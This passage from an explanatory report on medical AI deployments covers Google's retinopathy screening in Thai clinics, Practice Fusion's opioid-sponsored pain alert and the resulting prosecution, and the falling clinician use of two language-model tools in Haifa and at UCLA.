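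Google had good reason to expect accurate results. In their 2019 study, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues ran the model on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. It found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders found 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower than the graders', at 96% against 98%. But all the photographs in the study were clear enough to grade.

### Eight months in eleven clinics

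Google launched the Thai project in December 2018. Emma Beede, who studies how people use Google's health products, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the work. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to give no reading for photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Without dilating drops, a pupil opens wide only in a dim room, so a photograph taken in a bright room can come out partly dark. The rejection rate seems to have varied widely from place to place, since Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for the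 Thai accuracy study.

Slow internet connections caused a different kind of delay, because the software ran on remote servers and each image had to reach them before the nurse could get a result. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some appointments had to move to another day. Slow connections had mattered less under the old system, because they only delayed an email that nobody expected to be answered that day.

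When the system worked, people liked it. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients mostly cared more about what the visit would be like than about whether a person or a computer read their photographs.

### Who pays for an ungradable image

Under the original study protocol, a patient whose image the system rejected had to see an ophthalmologist, usually at another clinic on another day. The patient could lose a day's pay and face a long journey, especially without a car.

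Caution is medically sound because a blur or a dark patch may hide the part of the retina that shows the disease, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose her sight. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* gives some idea of the risk. Of 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable, 2,198 had no retinopathy at the next screening, 356 had some, and 1,013 still had ungradable images. About one in seven of those whose images could now be graded had the disease.

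That is too many to send home without another check, but six in seven had no retinopathy. These patients had only just been diagnosed with diabetes, so the share with retinopathy could well be higher among Thai patients who had had diabetes for years. Still, the Scottish figures make it plausible that the Thai nurses were often right when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the patient didn't need a referral.

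The nurses tried to work around the referral rule. Some retook photographs or edited them in the hope that the system would accept them, which took time. According to NZ Optics, others discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral might require too much time, money and travel. These nurses were trying to protect their patients from the rule, but a developer who looked only at enrolment figures might have concluded that they distrusted AI.

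The rule for rejecting unclear images combined two decisions. Engineers chose how clear an image had to be, and the study's designers chose what would happen to a patient whose image wasn't clear enough. Both were part of the specification, but only the first affects a test on stored images, because the test leaves out rejected images. If blurred images are also the hardest to read, rejecting more of them makes the model look more accurate, even though those patients would still need screening in a clinic.

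English researchers tested eight similar commercial systems on 201,438 English screening visits, according to Retinal Physician. All of them caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced disease, but the share of healthy patients they flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. In the pathway the researchers studied, flagged images go to a human grader, so an overcautious system wastes the grader's time, whereas the original Thai protocol made patients travel.

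### The accuracy study

While Beede's team was visiting clinics, another group in the same project was measuring the model's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safeguard, regional retina specialists also read every image. The researchers scored both the system and the regional specialists against reference answers from a separate panel of retina specialists. The results below are for vision-threatening disease.

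| | Deep-learning system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in sensitivity matters most, because screening is meant to find disease. Among 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the specialists would miss about 15 and the system about 9. In this test, the system also gave its readings in real time as clinics screened patients, whereas the 2019 test used stored photographs.

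These results are compatible with a rejection rate of one in five because the accuracy figures leave out ungradable images. Suppose 100 people come for screening and the system rejects the photographs of 20 of them. It reads the other 80 and gets 76 right. An accuracy study would report 95% accuracy, but only 76 of the 100 people go home with a correct answer, and a nurse with a full waiting room is likely to notice that.

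The study also excluded people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, and people who had already been diagnosed with severe retinopathy or had laser treatment. Excluding the second group makes sense because they are already under a specialist's care and don't need screening. Excluding the first removes some of the patients a clinic is most likely to have trouble screening. If nurses mostly discouraged people who lived far away from taking part, the participants may also have been those for whom a referral was least burdensome.

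In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Referring nearly a third of patients puts a heavy load on a country with 200 retinal specialists, even if most of the referrals were justified.

It is also unclear how many patients the accuracy figure represents. Its range of error, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about as wide as one would expect from 750 patients, not 7,651. Either the panel graded only a sample, or results differed a lot between sites. The finding that the system roughly matched specialists still holds, but the study is less precise than its size suggests.

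Neither study measured whether screening saved anyone's sight. Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven" in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the accuracy results. One of these benefits was that patients who got an immediate result would be more likely to keep a specialist appointment. They added that a faster diagnosis helps little if the patient can't get treatment.

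Evidence from elsewhere supports the hope that faster results would lead more patients to attend follow-up appointments. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), 51.5% of patients who heard the AI-supported result immediately attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening almost doubled the likelihood of attending follow-up. So Google was probably right to want same-day results. The same finding makes rejected images a more serious problem, because those patients go home without a result.

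### Changes to the protocol, and the position in 2026

During the study, Google changed the referral rule so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and referred only patients who seemed to need it. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, though she gives no figures. The team also considered training nurses to use judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to work with imperfect photographs.

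The new rule shifted the burden of a bad photograph from the patient to a specialist, as in the English arrangement. This was easier on patients and simple to introduce in a study where specialists were already reading every image, but it would be harder at national scale. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million patients, and if a fifth of them had an ungradable image, specialists would have 540,000 cases to review. Better lighting might help more than a better model, but somebody would have to pay for it in every clinic. Yuan and Lee noted in 2022 that the problems with cameras and slow connections still had no proven solution.

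Google has since licensed the model to Perceptra in Thailand and two companies in India. According to Google's announcement, the three companies together aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years once they had local approval. The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) puts Thailand's share at about one million people, or about 100,000 a year. Six million people in Thailand now have diabetes, so the screenings would reach fewer than 2% of them each year.

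The Thai government is still interested in AI screening. MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* quotes a blog post in which Google wrote that its work with the health ministry would prepare the way for using the model in public hospitals. The ministry's medical department has also registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares AI screening with screening by health workers.

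In August 2026, Bangkokbiznews (2026) published a press release about Perceptra joining Thailand's universal health-coverage scheme. In November, the ministry and the drug company Bayer announced plans to promote AI retinal screening, with a target of four million people, according to Sanook (2026). Neither is evidence that Google's model is now in wide use, because the first concerns Perceptra as a company and the second may involve another developer's software.

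### Was it a failure?

Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* is typical of press coverage of the field study, and its headline is fair about the first few months. Clinics that could have photographed dozens of people an hour sometimes managed only five, and patients had to travel because bad lighting had spoiled their photographs. Google could have learned much of this earlier and cheaply by taking a camera and a laptop to a few clinics on a busy morning and counting the rejected photographs.

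But field studies are meant to find such problems while they are still small, and this one led to a change in the rule that was hurting patients. Google published the findings within about 16 months of the launch. By contrast, Andrew Norden had warned at IBM that a rigorous study of Watson for Oncology would be commercially risky. Outsiders took three years to expose the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model. Michael Abramoff, who ran a company developing a rival eye-screening system, told MIT Technology Review that he was glad Google was willing to look at how clinics actually worked.

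Google still had an interest in a favorable account of the project. Its employees did the fieldwork and it helped fund the accuracy study, so an independent count of rejected images and wasted journeys would be stronger evidence than Google's assurance that the new rule helped. The original referral rule can reasonably be called a failure, but that word is too strong for the whole project, which found the fault and corrected it while specialists were still checking every image.

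## Practice Fusion: a pain alert paid for by an opioid maker

Tens of thousands of American clinicians used the electronic health record made by Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company. In July 2016, the company added an alert about pain, for which a maker of opioid painkillers had agreed to pay almost $1 million, expecting it to increase opioid sales. Google changed its Thai referral rule after learning that it hurt patients, but Practice Fusion kept its alert running for nearly three years, although people there and at the opioid maker knew what it was for.

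Most of the public evidence comes from the criminal case against Practice Fusion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) sets out what the company admitted. The department's *Information* (2020), the formal charge, quotes more of the drug company's internal documents and goes further on some points. Both call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". Brouwer (2020), a reporter for the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, by matching the filings with other documents about the programme.

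### Free software and sponsored alerts

Practice Fusion generally gave its software to doctors for free. According to the law firm Dorsey's *$145 Million Settlement* (2020), the company relied on drug advertising rather than software sales for revenue. It also charged drug companies for clinical alerts, which appeared while a doctor had a patient's chart open and suggested a test, assessment or documentation suited to that patient.

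Such an alert can be worth more to a drug company than a banner advertisement, because it looks like medical advice and arrives as the doctor is deciding what to do. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned the company's salesperson on the opioid account that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions "has legal implications" that banner advertisements don't have.

The drug company paid for these alerts. Doctors paid nothing, so Practice Fusion had less reason to care what they thought of the alerts than a vendor that depended on their fees would.

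A sponsored alert can give good advice. An earlier sponsor made vaccines, and a reminder about an overdue vaccine can benefit both the patient and the manufacturer. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes thirteen arrangements besides the pain alert that the government believed were meant to raise drug sales. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert and the patients who would trigger it, and sometimes draft the wording. Practice Fusion settled those claims without any finding of liability.

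### How the company sold the alert

The two companies began talking in autumn 2013. One early idea was a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, based on factors such as a history of substance abuse. Christina Nolan, the federal prosecutor in Vermont who brought the case, said the drug company was "uninterested" in the idea, according to the local news site VTDigger.

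By March 2015 doctors had become more cautious about opioids, and the average dose of the sponsor's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion offered to base an alert on the "brand objectives" of the sponsor's three extended-release opioids. These drugs act longer than immediate-release opioids and carry a greater risk of overdose and death. The sponsor wanted to reach patients taking immediate-release opioids and patients who had never been prescribed an opioid.

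Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the sponsor 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The account manager told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. The sponsor agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, and took the money from the marketing budgets of its three brands. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not promote the sponsor's products. But in its notes from the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for those products, and the alert's designers worked to that definition rather than the contract's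 terms.

### What the doctor saw

The finished product consisted of three alerts, all driven by simple rules:

1. A prompt encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested the Brief Pain Inventory. This questionnaire covers how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient's life.
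3. If a patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, a third alert called for a follow-up plan.

To fill in the plan, the doctor opened a drop-down menu of ten options, listed alphabetically. They included biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy and other non-drug treatment, referral to a pain specialist, surgery and "pain resolved". The seventh was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

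On the screen, this looked like a fairly neutral list. The drug company influenced it through small choices. Its director of online marketing, who was not a doctor, had asked for a box to record that an extended-release opioid had been started, thinking it would make prescribers reconsider the patient's therapy. In the final menu, extended-release opioids appeared as the few words in brackets. The marketing team also helped choose the questionnaire. A physician at the company listed among their concerns that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids, and that the programme must not look as if it was changing prescriptions.

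### Departures from medical guidelines

The CDC published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in mid-March 2016, more than three months before the alert went live. People designing the alert at both companies, including Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, read the guideline but did not build its recommendations into the alert.

| CDC guideline | Pain alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer non-drug treatments and non-opioid drugs for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with everything else |
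| Start with immediate-release opioids if a patient needs an opioid | Listed both kinds, even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Listed them for patients with a pain score of 4, whether or not the pain was continuous |

A patient who came in with a sprained ankle in September and a toothache in November could trigger the third alert by rating the pain of each at 5. The doctor would then see extended-release opioids among the options, even though neither pain was chronic.

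The rest of the menu came partly from an article on opioid abuse in the New England Journal of Medicine. The sponsor asked for the treatments named in the article, plus opioids. The article warned that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. It also recommended precautions against misuse, such as screening patients for substance-use disorders, but the designers left these out.

The alert also departed from the quality measure attached to the contract. The measure specified a follow-up plan whenever an assessment found pain, but the alert prompted for one only when the pain exceeded a threshold or was chronic. This departure would, if anything, have reduced the number of prompts, so it is weaker evidence of the sponsor's influence than the other departures.

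Although the alert never ordered a drug and any doctor could choose physical therapy, it listed strong opioids regardless of the doctor's expertise. The sponsor's leading product was supposed to be prescribed only by clinicians who knew how to use such drugs for chronic pain.

### Did it change prescribing?

The alert ran from 6 July 2016 until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016, it had reached 97,000 clinicians and covered 7.5 million patients. That December, Practice Fusion told the sponsor it saw "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids.

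Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The U.S. Department of Justice inferred from this difference that the alerts had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. This is plausible but uncertain, because clinicians who see more patients in pain would receive more alerts and would probably prescribe more opioids anyway. The sponsor's marketers mentioned a test group and a control group, which could have dealt with this problem, but neither court document gives the two prescribing rates or explains how the companies formed the groups.

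The harm to patients is also inferred. Some harm seems likely given the size of the programme and the danger of the drugs, but nobody in the case measured it, and neither document contains a count of addictions, overdoses or deaths caused by the alert.

In public, however, the companies presented results that suggested opioid treatment had declined. Their symposium poster reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alert had also led clinicians to write thousands more care plans a month. For example, if the number of plans had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number mentioning opioids would have risen from 331 to 404. The poster gave no figures for actual opioid prescriptions and did not mention that the alert was meant to increase them.

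Practice Fusion also told the sponsor that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids later reported less pain, the lowest share for any of the treatments compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients with the worst pain, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the drugs work, but a company trying to improve pain care would have wanted to look into it. At the same meeting, one of the sponsor's lawyers considered pausing the programme because it had not had a proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied material for a review without explaining the commercial aim, and the alerts continued.

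### The settlement

On 27 January 2020 the Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million. About $26 million was a criminal fine and the forfeited payment from the sponsor. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, which covered the thirteen other sponsored alerts and an allegation that the company had obtained federal certification by misrepresenting what its software could do. The total therefore does not measure the harm done by the pain alert.

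The prosecution of Practice Fusion was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges if the company admitted the facts, published documents about its conduct and had an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before use. Its parent company, Veradigm (2020), reported in a filing that the period of outside oversight was three years. According to the agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion had not disclosed the scheme even after prosecutors formally requested documents about the sponsor.

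Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had broken this agreement too. The two sides settled the dispute in a letter dated 17 March 2022 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Practice Fusion, Inc*, 2022).

### Why better data would not have helped

Epic and its hospital customers both wanted earlier treatment of sepsis, so a better label and model brought them closer to that goal. Practice Fusion's alert had no comparable technical fault. It read the pain scores, fired when its rules were met and displayed the menu its designers had approved.

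Suppose the company had replaced those rules with a model trained on millions of records to predict which patients a doctor would switch to an extended-release opioid after a prompt. The model might have had an excellent AUROC and passed external validation. It would also have found the sponsor's potential customers more efficiently than the rules did. Accuracy tests measure how well a model predicts its target, so they would not have shown that this target was wrong for the patients.

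Medical reviewers inside the companies did not correct the design either. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain with these drugs, approved it, as did a physician at the drug company. The drug company's money shaped the alert's advice, unlike at MD Anderson, where weak purchasing controls wasted money.

### What could have warned the doctors

Doctors were unlikely to notice the problem in their own practice. If the alert caused 50,000 extra prescriptions among 97,000 clinicians, it caused about one for every two clinicians over nearly three years.

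The sponsor's name would have been a better clue. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists the facts that federal rules already required for decision support in certified records, including the funding source, developer, date and a citation. Practice Fusion's contract named the drug company as the funding source, but neither court document establishes whether doctors could see this. Even if they could, they might have had to click to find it, and the doctors in McDonald's 1980 study showed little interest in reading the citations behind their reminders. The sponsor's name also wouldn't have revealed that marketers had edited the alert.

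Comparing the triggers and the menu with the CDC guideline would have been the most useful check. An independent pain specialist could probably have found the main discrepancies in an afternoon, without seeing internal emails. Few doctors would do this for every alert in their software, but a medical society or certifying body could do it for them. Prescribing figures for clinicians with and without the alert would also have helped. Practice Fusion could analyse prescribing across its whole platform, but it reported the shift to the sponsor and left it off the public poster.

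### Disclosure rules in 2026

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health records, later required much more disclosure. From January 2025, vendors that supplied predictive tools, such as sepsis warnings, with their certified records had to give users access to 31 facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts covered, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it worked and how its maker would monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

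In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping both requirements for predictive tools. It finalized the change in October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect on 28 December. The whole rule, which also removes 14 other certification criteria, is expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The pain alert used fixed rules, so the 31-item list would probably not have applied to it. Accounts of the new rule focus on predictive tools, and it is less clear whether vendors must still name the funder of a simple alert.

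ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that compliance discouraged investment. The first point is believable, but a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that hospital safety and purchasing teams were the real readers. From 28 December, those teams will have to ask for the information in their contracts. A small practice using free software may have no such team and little power to negotiate, which leaves it most exposed to another sponsored alert.

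The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and said it would ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). The law firm Covington did not consider this a fundamental change (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The exemption depends on what the software does and how clinicians can use it, not on who paid for it.

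Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which still forbids vendors to take money for recommending drugs that federal health programmes pay for. But prosecutors need evidence of the payment and its purpose, and in this case they announced charges about nine months after the alert had stopped.

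## Two language-model tools that doctors used less and less

Practice Fusion's pain alert appeared whether or not a doctor wanted it. In 2026, researchers reported on two language-model tools that doctors were free to ignore. One gave advice in an Israeli emergency department, and the other summarised patients' charts in Los Angeles. Use of each tool fell by about half within weeks or months, although experts approved of the advice and clinicians who had the summaries reported less strain.

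### SHAKED in the emergency department

Shahar Shelly, head of neurology at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, developed SHAKED there by combining several language models. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), it analyses every emergency patient's data in real time and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. Nature Medicine published the study of SHAKED, and Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) summarises the results.

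The study lasted four weeks and covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units. Doctors in one unit could open SHAKED, while those in the other worked as usual. A Rambam registration republished by the website Syfrah (2025) seems to describe the same project, since Shelly leads it and it compares two emergency wings. The registration lists the research as observational. If nobody assigned patients to the units at random, differences between the patients or staff could hide an effect of the tool or make it look as if there were one.

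Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But adoption fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED (the chance of opening it divided by the chance of not opening it) also fell by 28% with each further hour on shift. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 42% chance after one hour, 21% after four and 7% after eight.

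Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but a gap that large would appear about one time in thirteen if the tool made no difference.

The unchanged length of stay is only weak evidence against the advice, because doctors often didn't read it. If reading it saved 20 minutes per patient and doctors read it for half of their patients, the average stay would fall by 10 minutes out of 294, which a four-week study could easily miss. A patient's stay also depends on waits for laboratory results and free beds, which SHAKED couldn't shorten.

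The developers have since made larger claims, telling Ynetnews in July 2026 that SHAKED, by then in use for six months, had cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. A developer's statement to a news site is weaker evidence than a comparison of two units. The tool may also have changed. The Hebrew article *From Apparent Stroke to Suspected Abuse* (Hadar, 2026) describes it sending alerts to doctors' computers about patients who might soon deteriorate. Alerts reach doctors who have stopped opening the program, but they can also cause alert fatigue, as Epic's sepsis warnings did.

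### Epic's chart summaries at UCLA

The second tool, made by Epic, summarises a patient's earlier notes for a clinician preparing for an outpatient visit. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes the trial the university ran before introducing the tool across its health system. The trial randomly assigned 284 clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to have the summaries or work as usual. The clinicians knew which group they were in.

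The tool picks recent notes, or the clinician chooses some, and a language model summarizes them. The limit is 30 notes or 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words), according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026). A patient with a long illness can easily have more.

SHAKED might suggest a diagnosis, but Epic's tool only condenses what colleagues have already written. According to its registration, the tool "does not provide clinical decision support". *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test of an earlier version at NYU Langone Health in New York, calls automated summaries a new form of decision support. Summaries are an aid to decisions, but the registration is right in the narrow sense that they contain no advice, warning or risk score.

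A summary can still affect treatment. One at NYU wrongly stated that a patient was not taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a doctor who believed it might have prescribed a second one. A summary can also mislead without stating anything false. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a doctor's notes from an Epic conference, describes a patient at the Hartford health system who was losing weight. The summary drew mainly on written notes and left out a lung mass that a scan had found. Checking each sentence of the summary against the notes would not have revealed the omission.

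Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises the preprint in which Chin, Zhu and colleagues reported the UCLA results. Over 90 days, the tool produced 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. The table compares the main results with those from Haifa.

| Measure | SHAKED | Epic's summaries at UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 99 of 100 outputs appropriate | – |
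| Use | 68%, falling to 30% in four weeks | 21.5% of summaries in the first month, 10.5% in the third |
| Users' opinions | – | Net Promoter Score of −22; 57.1% had concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations |
| Reported workload | – | Task load down 27.4 points out of 400; burnout down 0.20 points and work exhaustion down 0.24 on a 4-point scale |
| Time | Same length of stay in both units | 1.2 seconds saved per encounter |

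### Reading the conflicting measures

Measures of the same tool can support different decisions and all be correct, because they measure different things. An administrator would keep SHAKED based on the expert ratings alone, but might drop it based only on the usage figures. At UCLA, the reported workload favours keeping the summaries, while the opinions and usage count against them.

Expert ratings measure whether the advice is sound. With one bad output in a sample of 100, the true rate of bad outputs could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would matter in a busy department. A more basic problem is that sound advice may not be useful. Watson, for example, recommended a treatment that Jupiter Medical Center's oncologists had already identified. The reviewers only had to judge the advice, but a doctor on shift also has to decide whether reading it is worth the time.

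Usage rates measure what doctors choose to do under real conditions, but they depend on what counts as an occasion for use. UCLA's tool generated summaries automatically, presumably including some for patients the clinician had seen the week before and remembered well. Ignoring those summaries was sensible, so 14.2% may understate how often clinicians used the tool when it could have helped. The figure may also miss clinicians who read a summary without clicking on anything, which was possible if UCLA's summaries appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, as NYU's did.

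Higher use isn't always better, either. Five of the 22 clinicians in the NYU pilot sometimes skipped full-length notes because they had the summary, which saves time but is risky if the summary is wrong. Shelly himself worries about doctors depending on SHAKED, and in October 2026 he warned that continual help could erode their ability to make decisions, according to the Hebrew article *Humans Err More* (Shahaf, 2026). He wants such systems to leave one step of the reasoning to the doctor.

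The Net Promoter Score is calculated by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend a product, then subtracting the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. A score of −22 could mean that 20% answered 9 or 10, 42% answered 0 to 6 and 38% answered 7 or 8. Because a lukewarm 6 counts the same as a 0, the score doesn't support Yesil Science's description of clinicians who "hated" the tool. It does show that few would have recommended it to colleagues.

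Opinions also depend on who gives them. In the NYU pilot, 64% of the clinicians said they would prefer to work at a practice that offered the summaries. They were volunteers who had taken part in earlier digital projects, so they probably liked new software more than most of their colleagues did. (Companies that train chatbots on users' approval also have to consider whose approval they are collecting.)

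For UCLA's task-load score, clinicians rated the mental demand, time pressure, physical demand and effort of preparing for a visit, each from 0 to 100. For comparison, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, describes a randomised trial of two AI scribes, which draft notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Task load fell by 39.9 points with one product and 31.7 with the other.

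A drop of 27.4 points is surprisingly large for a tool whose output clinicians ignored about six times out of seven. If all the relief had come from the summaries they used, the load for each of those visits would have had to fall by about 190 points, nearly half of the scale. But people don't calculate an average when they fill in a questionnaire. Clinicians may have used the summaries mainly for the charts they dreaded, and thought mostly of those charts when they answered. They also knew which group they were in, so some of the drop may reflect an expectation that the tool would help, or disappointment among those who didn't get it.

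Stanford piloted a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of clinicians thought it saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. But the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) still reports significant reductions in burnout. These findings may both be right, since a summary can take less effort to write without taking less time. However, only ten physicians answered the burnout survey, and two of them had higher burnout scores than before.

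The UCLA time logs are less likely to be mistaken for evidence of a benefit, because the average saving was only 1.2 seconds per encounter, counting encounters in which nobody used the summary. If the whole saving came from the 14.2% of summaries that clinicians used, it would be only about eight seconds for each one. The logs don't record whether a clinician noticed something important in that time, and none of these measures tracks whether patients became healthier.

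### Why use fell

Yesil attributes the fall in SHAKED's use to fatigue. The effect of time on shift fits this explanation, but by the eighth hour the department may also be fuller, and the doctor may be finishing with patients whose problems are already clear. If fatigue is the reason, the pattern is worrying, because tired doctors are probably the most likely to miss something.

Fatigue during a shift also can't explain the whole decline, because use should recover at the start of the next shift. Tiredness could lower use between the first week and the fourth only if shifts got longer or exhaustion built up over the month. The researchers could test this by comparing use in the first hour of each shift across the weeks. If doctors opened SHAKED less often in that hour by the fourth week, something other than a long shift was putting them off.

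Novelty is a better explanation for a decline over weeks. People try a new program out of curiosity, then use it only as often as they find worthwhile. UCLA also held weekly question sessions for the first three weeks, which may have raised early use. If novelty were the main cause, use would fall quickly and then level off, but neither study lasted long enough to show where it would settle.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) gives a longer record of use, from a European university hospital that put a language-model assistant inside its Epic records. Over five months, 1,028 people used the assistant, and more than half of clinicians did so at least weekly. So doctors don't inevitably stop using such a tool, particularly one that answers questions they choose to ask. Still, the 28 doctors in the one-month pilot averaged about 17 conversations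 each, while users after the wider release averaged about three a month. The two groups differed, and some people may have joined late, but the gap is a reason not to predict routine use from a pilot.

Yesil Science attributes the UCLA results to distrust. A clinician who checks every summary against the chart saves no time, which fits the 1.2 seconds. But the 57.1% who had concerns include people worried about the tool's limitations as well as its errors. At NYU, clinicians who gave feedback on 444 summaries marked 86 as too short or missing important information, but only 13 as inaccurate or invented. If UCLA's clinicians had similar experiences, many of them may have trusted the summaries' contents but worried about omissions. Distrust is a less obvious explanation for SHAKED, given its ratings, although doctors can distrust sound advice if they can't check it quickly.

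Finally, doctors may have learned when the tools were worth opening. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations as for other work. Yesil interprets this as a preference for help with complex decisions, but the tool may have been more convenient for those consultations.

The UCLA figures suggest a similar change. The share of clinicians who used the summaries at all fell from 88.7% in the first month to 66.2% in the third. If every clinician received about the same number of summaries, those who used the tool used about 24% of theirs in the first month and about 16% in the third. In that case, the decline came partly from clinicians who stopped using the tool and partly from others who used it less.

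Selective use would make sense if summaries helped much with only some charts. In the NYU pilot, the six clinicians who had spent longest reviewing charts cut their time from 5 minutes 58 seconds per visit to 5 minutes 9 seconds, while the other eleven saved one second. The pilot had no control group, so some of that improvement may be chance, because people with unusually high times in one period tend to have lower ones in the next. UCLA could test the idea more directly by checking whether clinicians kept opening summaries of long charts after they stopped opening those of short ones.

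At UCLA, fading novelty and selective use together seem the most likely reasons for the decline. Most clinicians kept using the tool occasionally and reported less strain, but few could have saved much time by using it more. The argument that doctors chose sensibly when to use the tool is weaker for SHAKED, because nothing in the results suggests that patients seen late in a shift needed less thought.

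Hartford's experience supports the view that the job matters. Lin reports that use of Epic's summaries dropped quickly in Hartford's outpatient clinics, but its hospital doctors were very happy with theirs. Novelty and fatigue could affect both groups, so neither readily explains the difference. The hospital doctors got a draft account of the patient's stay, which was exactly what they wanted, while the outpatient summaries were "not wrong" but incomplete and less relevant to the visit. In one example, a six-paragraph summary covered only some of the patient's 21 problems.

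These are one listener's conference notes and include no usage figures, but Hartford responded to the difference by shelving the outpatient version for later review. Epic is planning major additions to that version. Penda Health in Kenya also redesigned its assistant after clinicians used only part of what it offered.

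## Penda Health's AI Consult: a tool redesigned until clinicians used it

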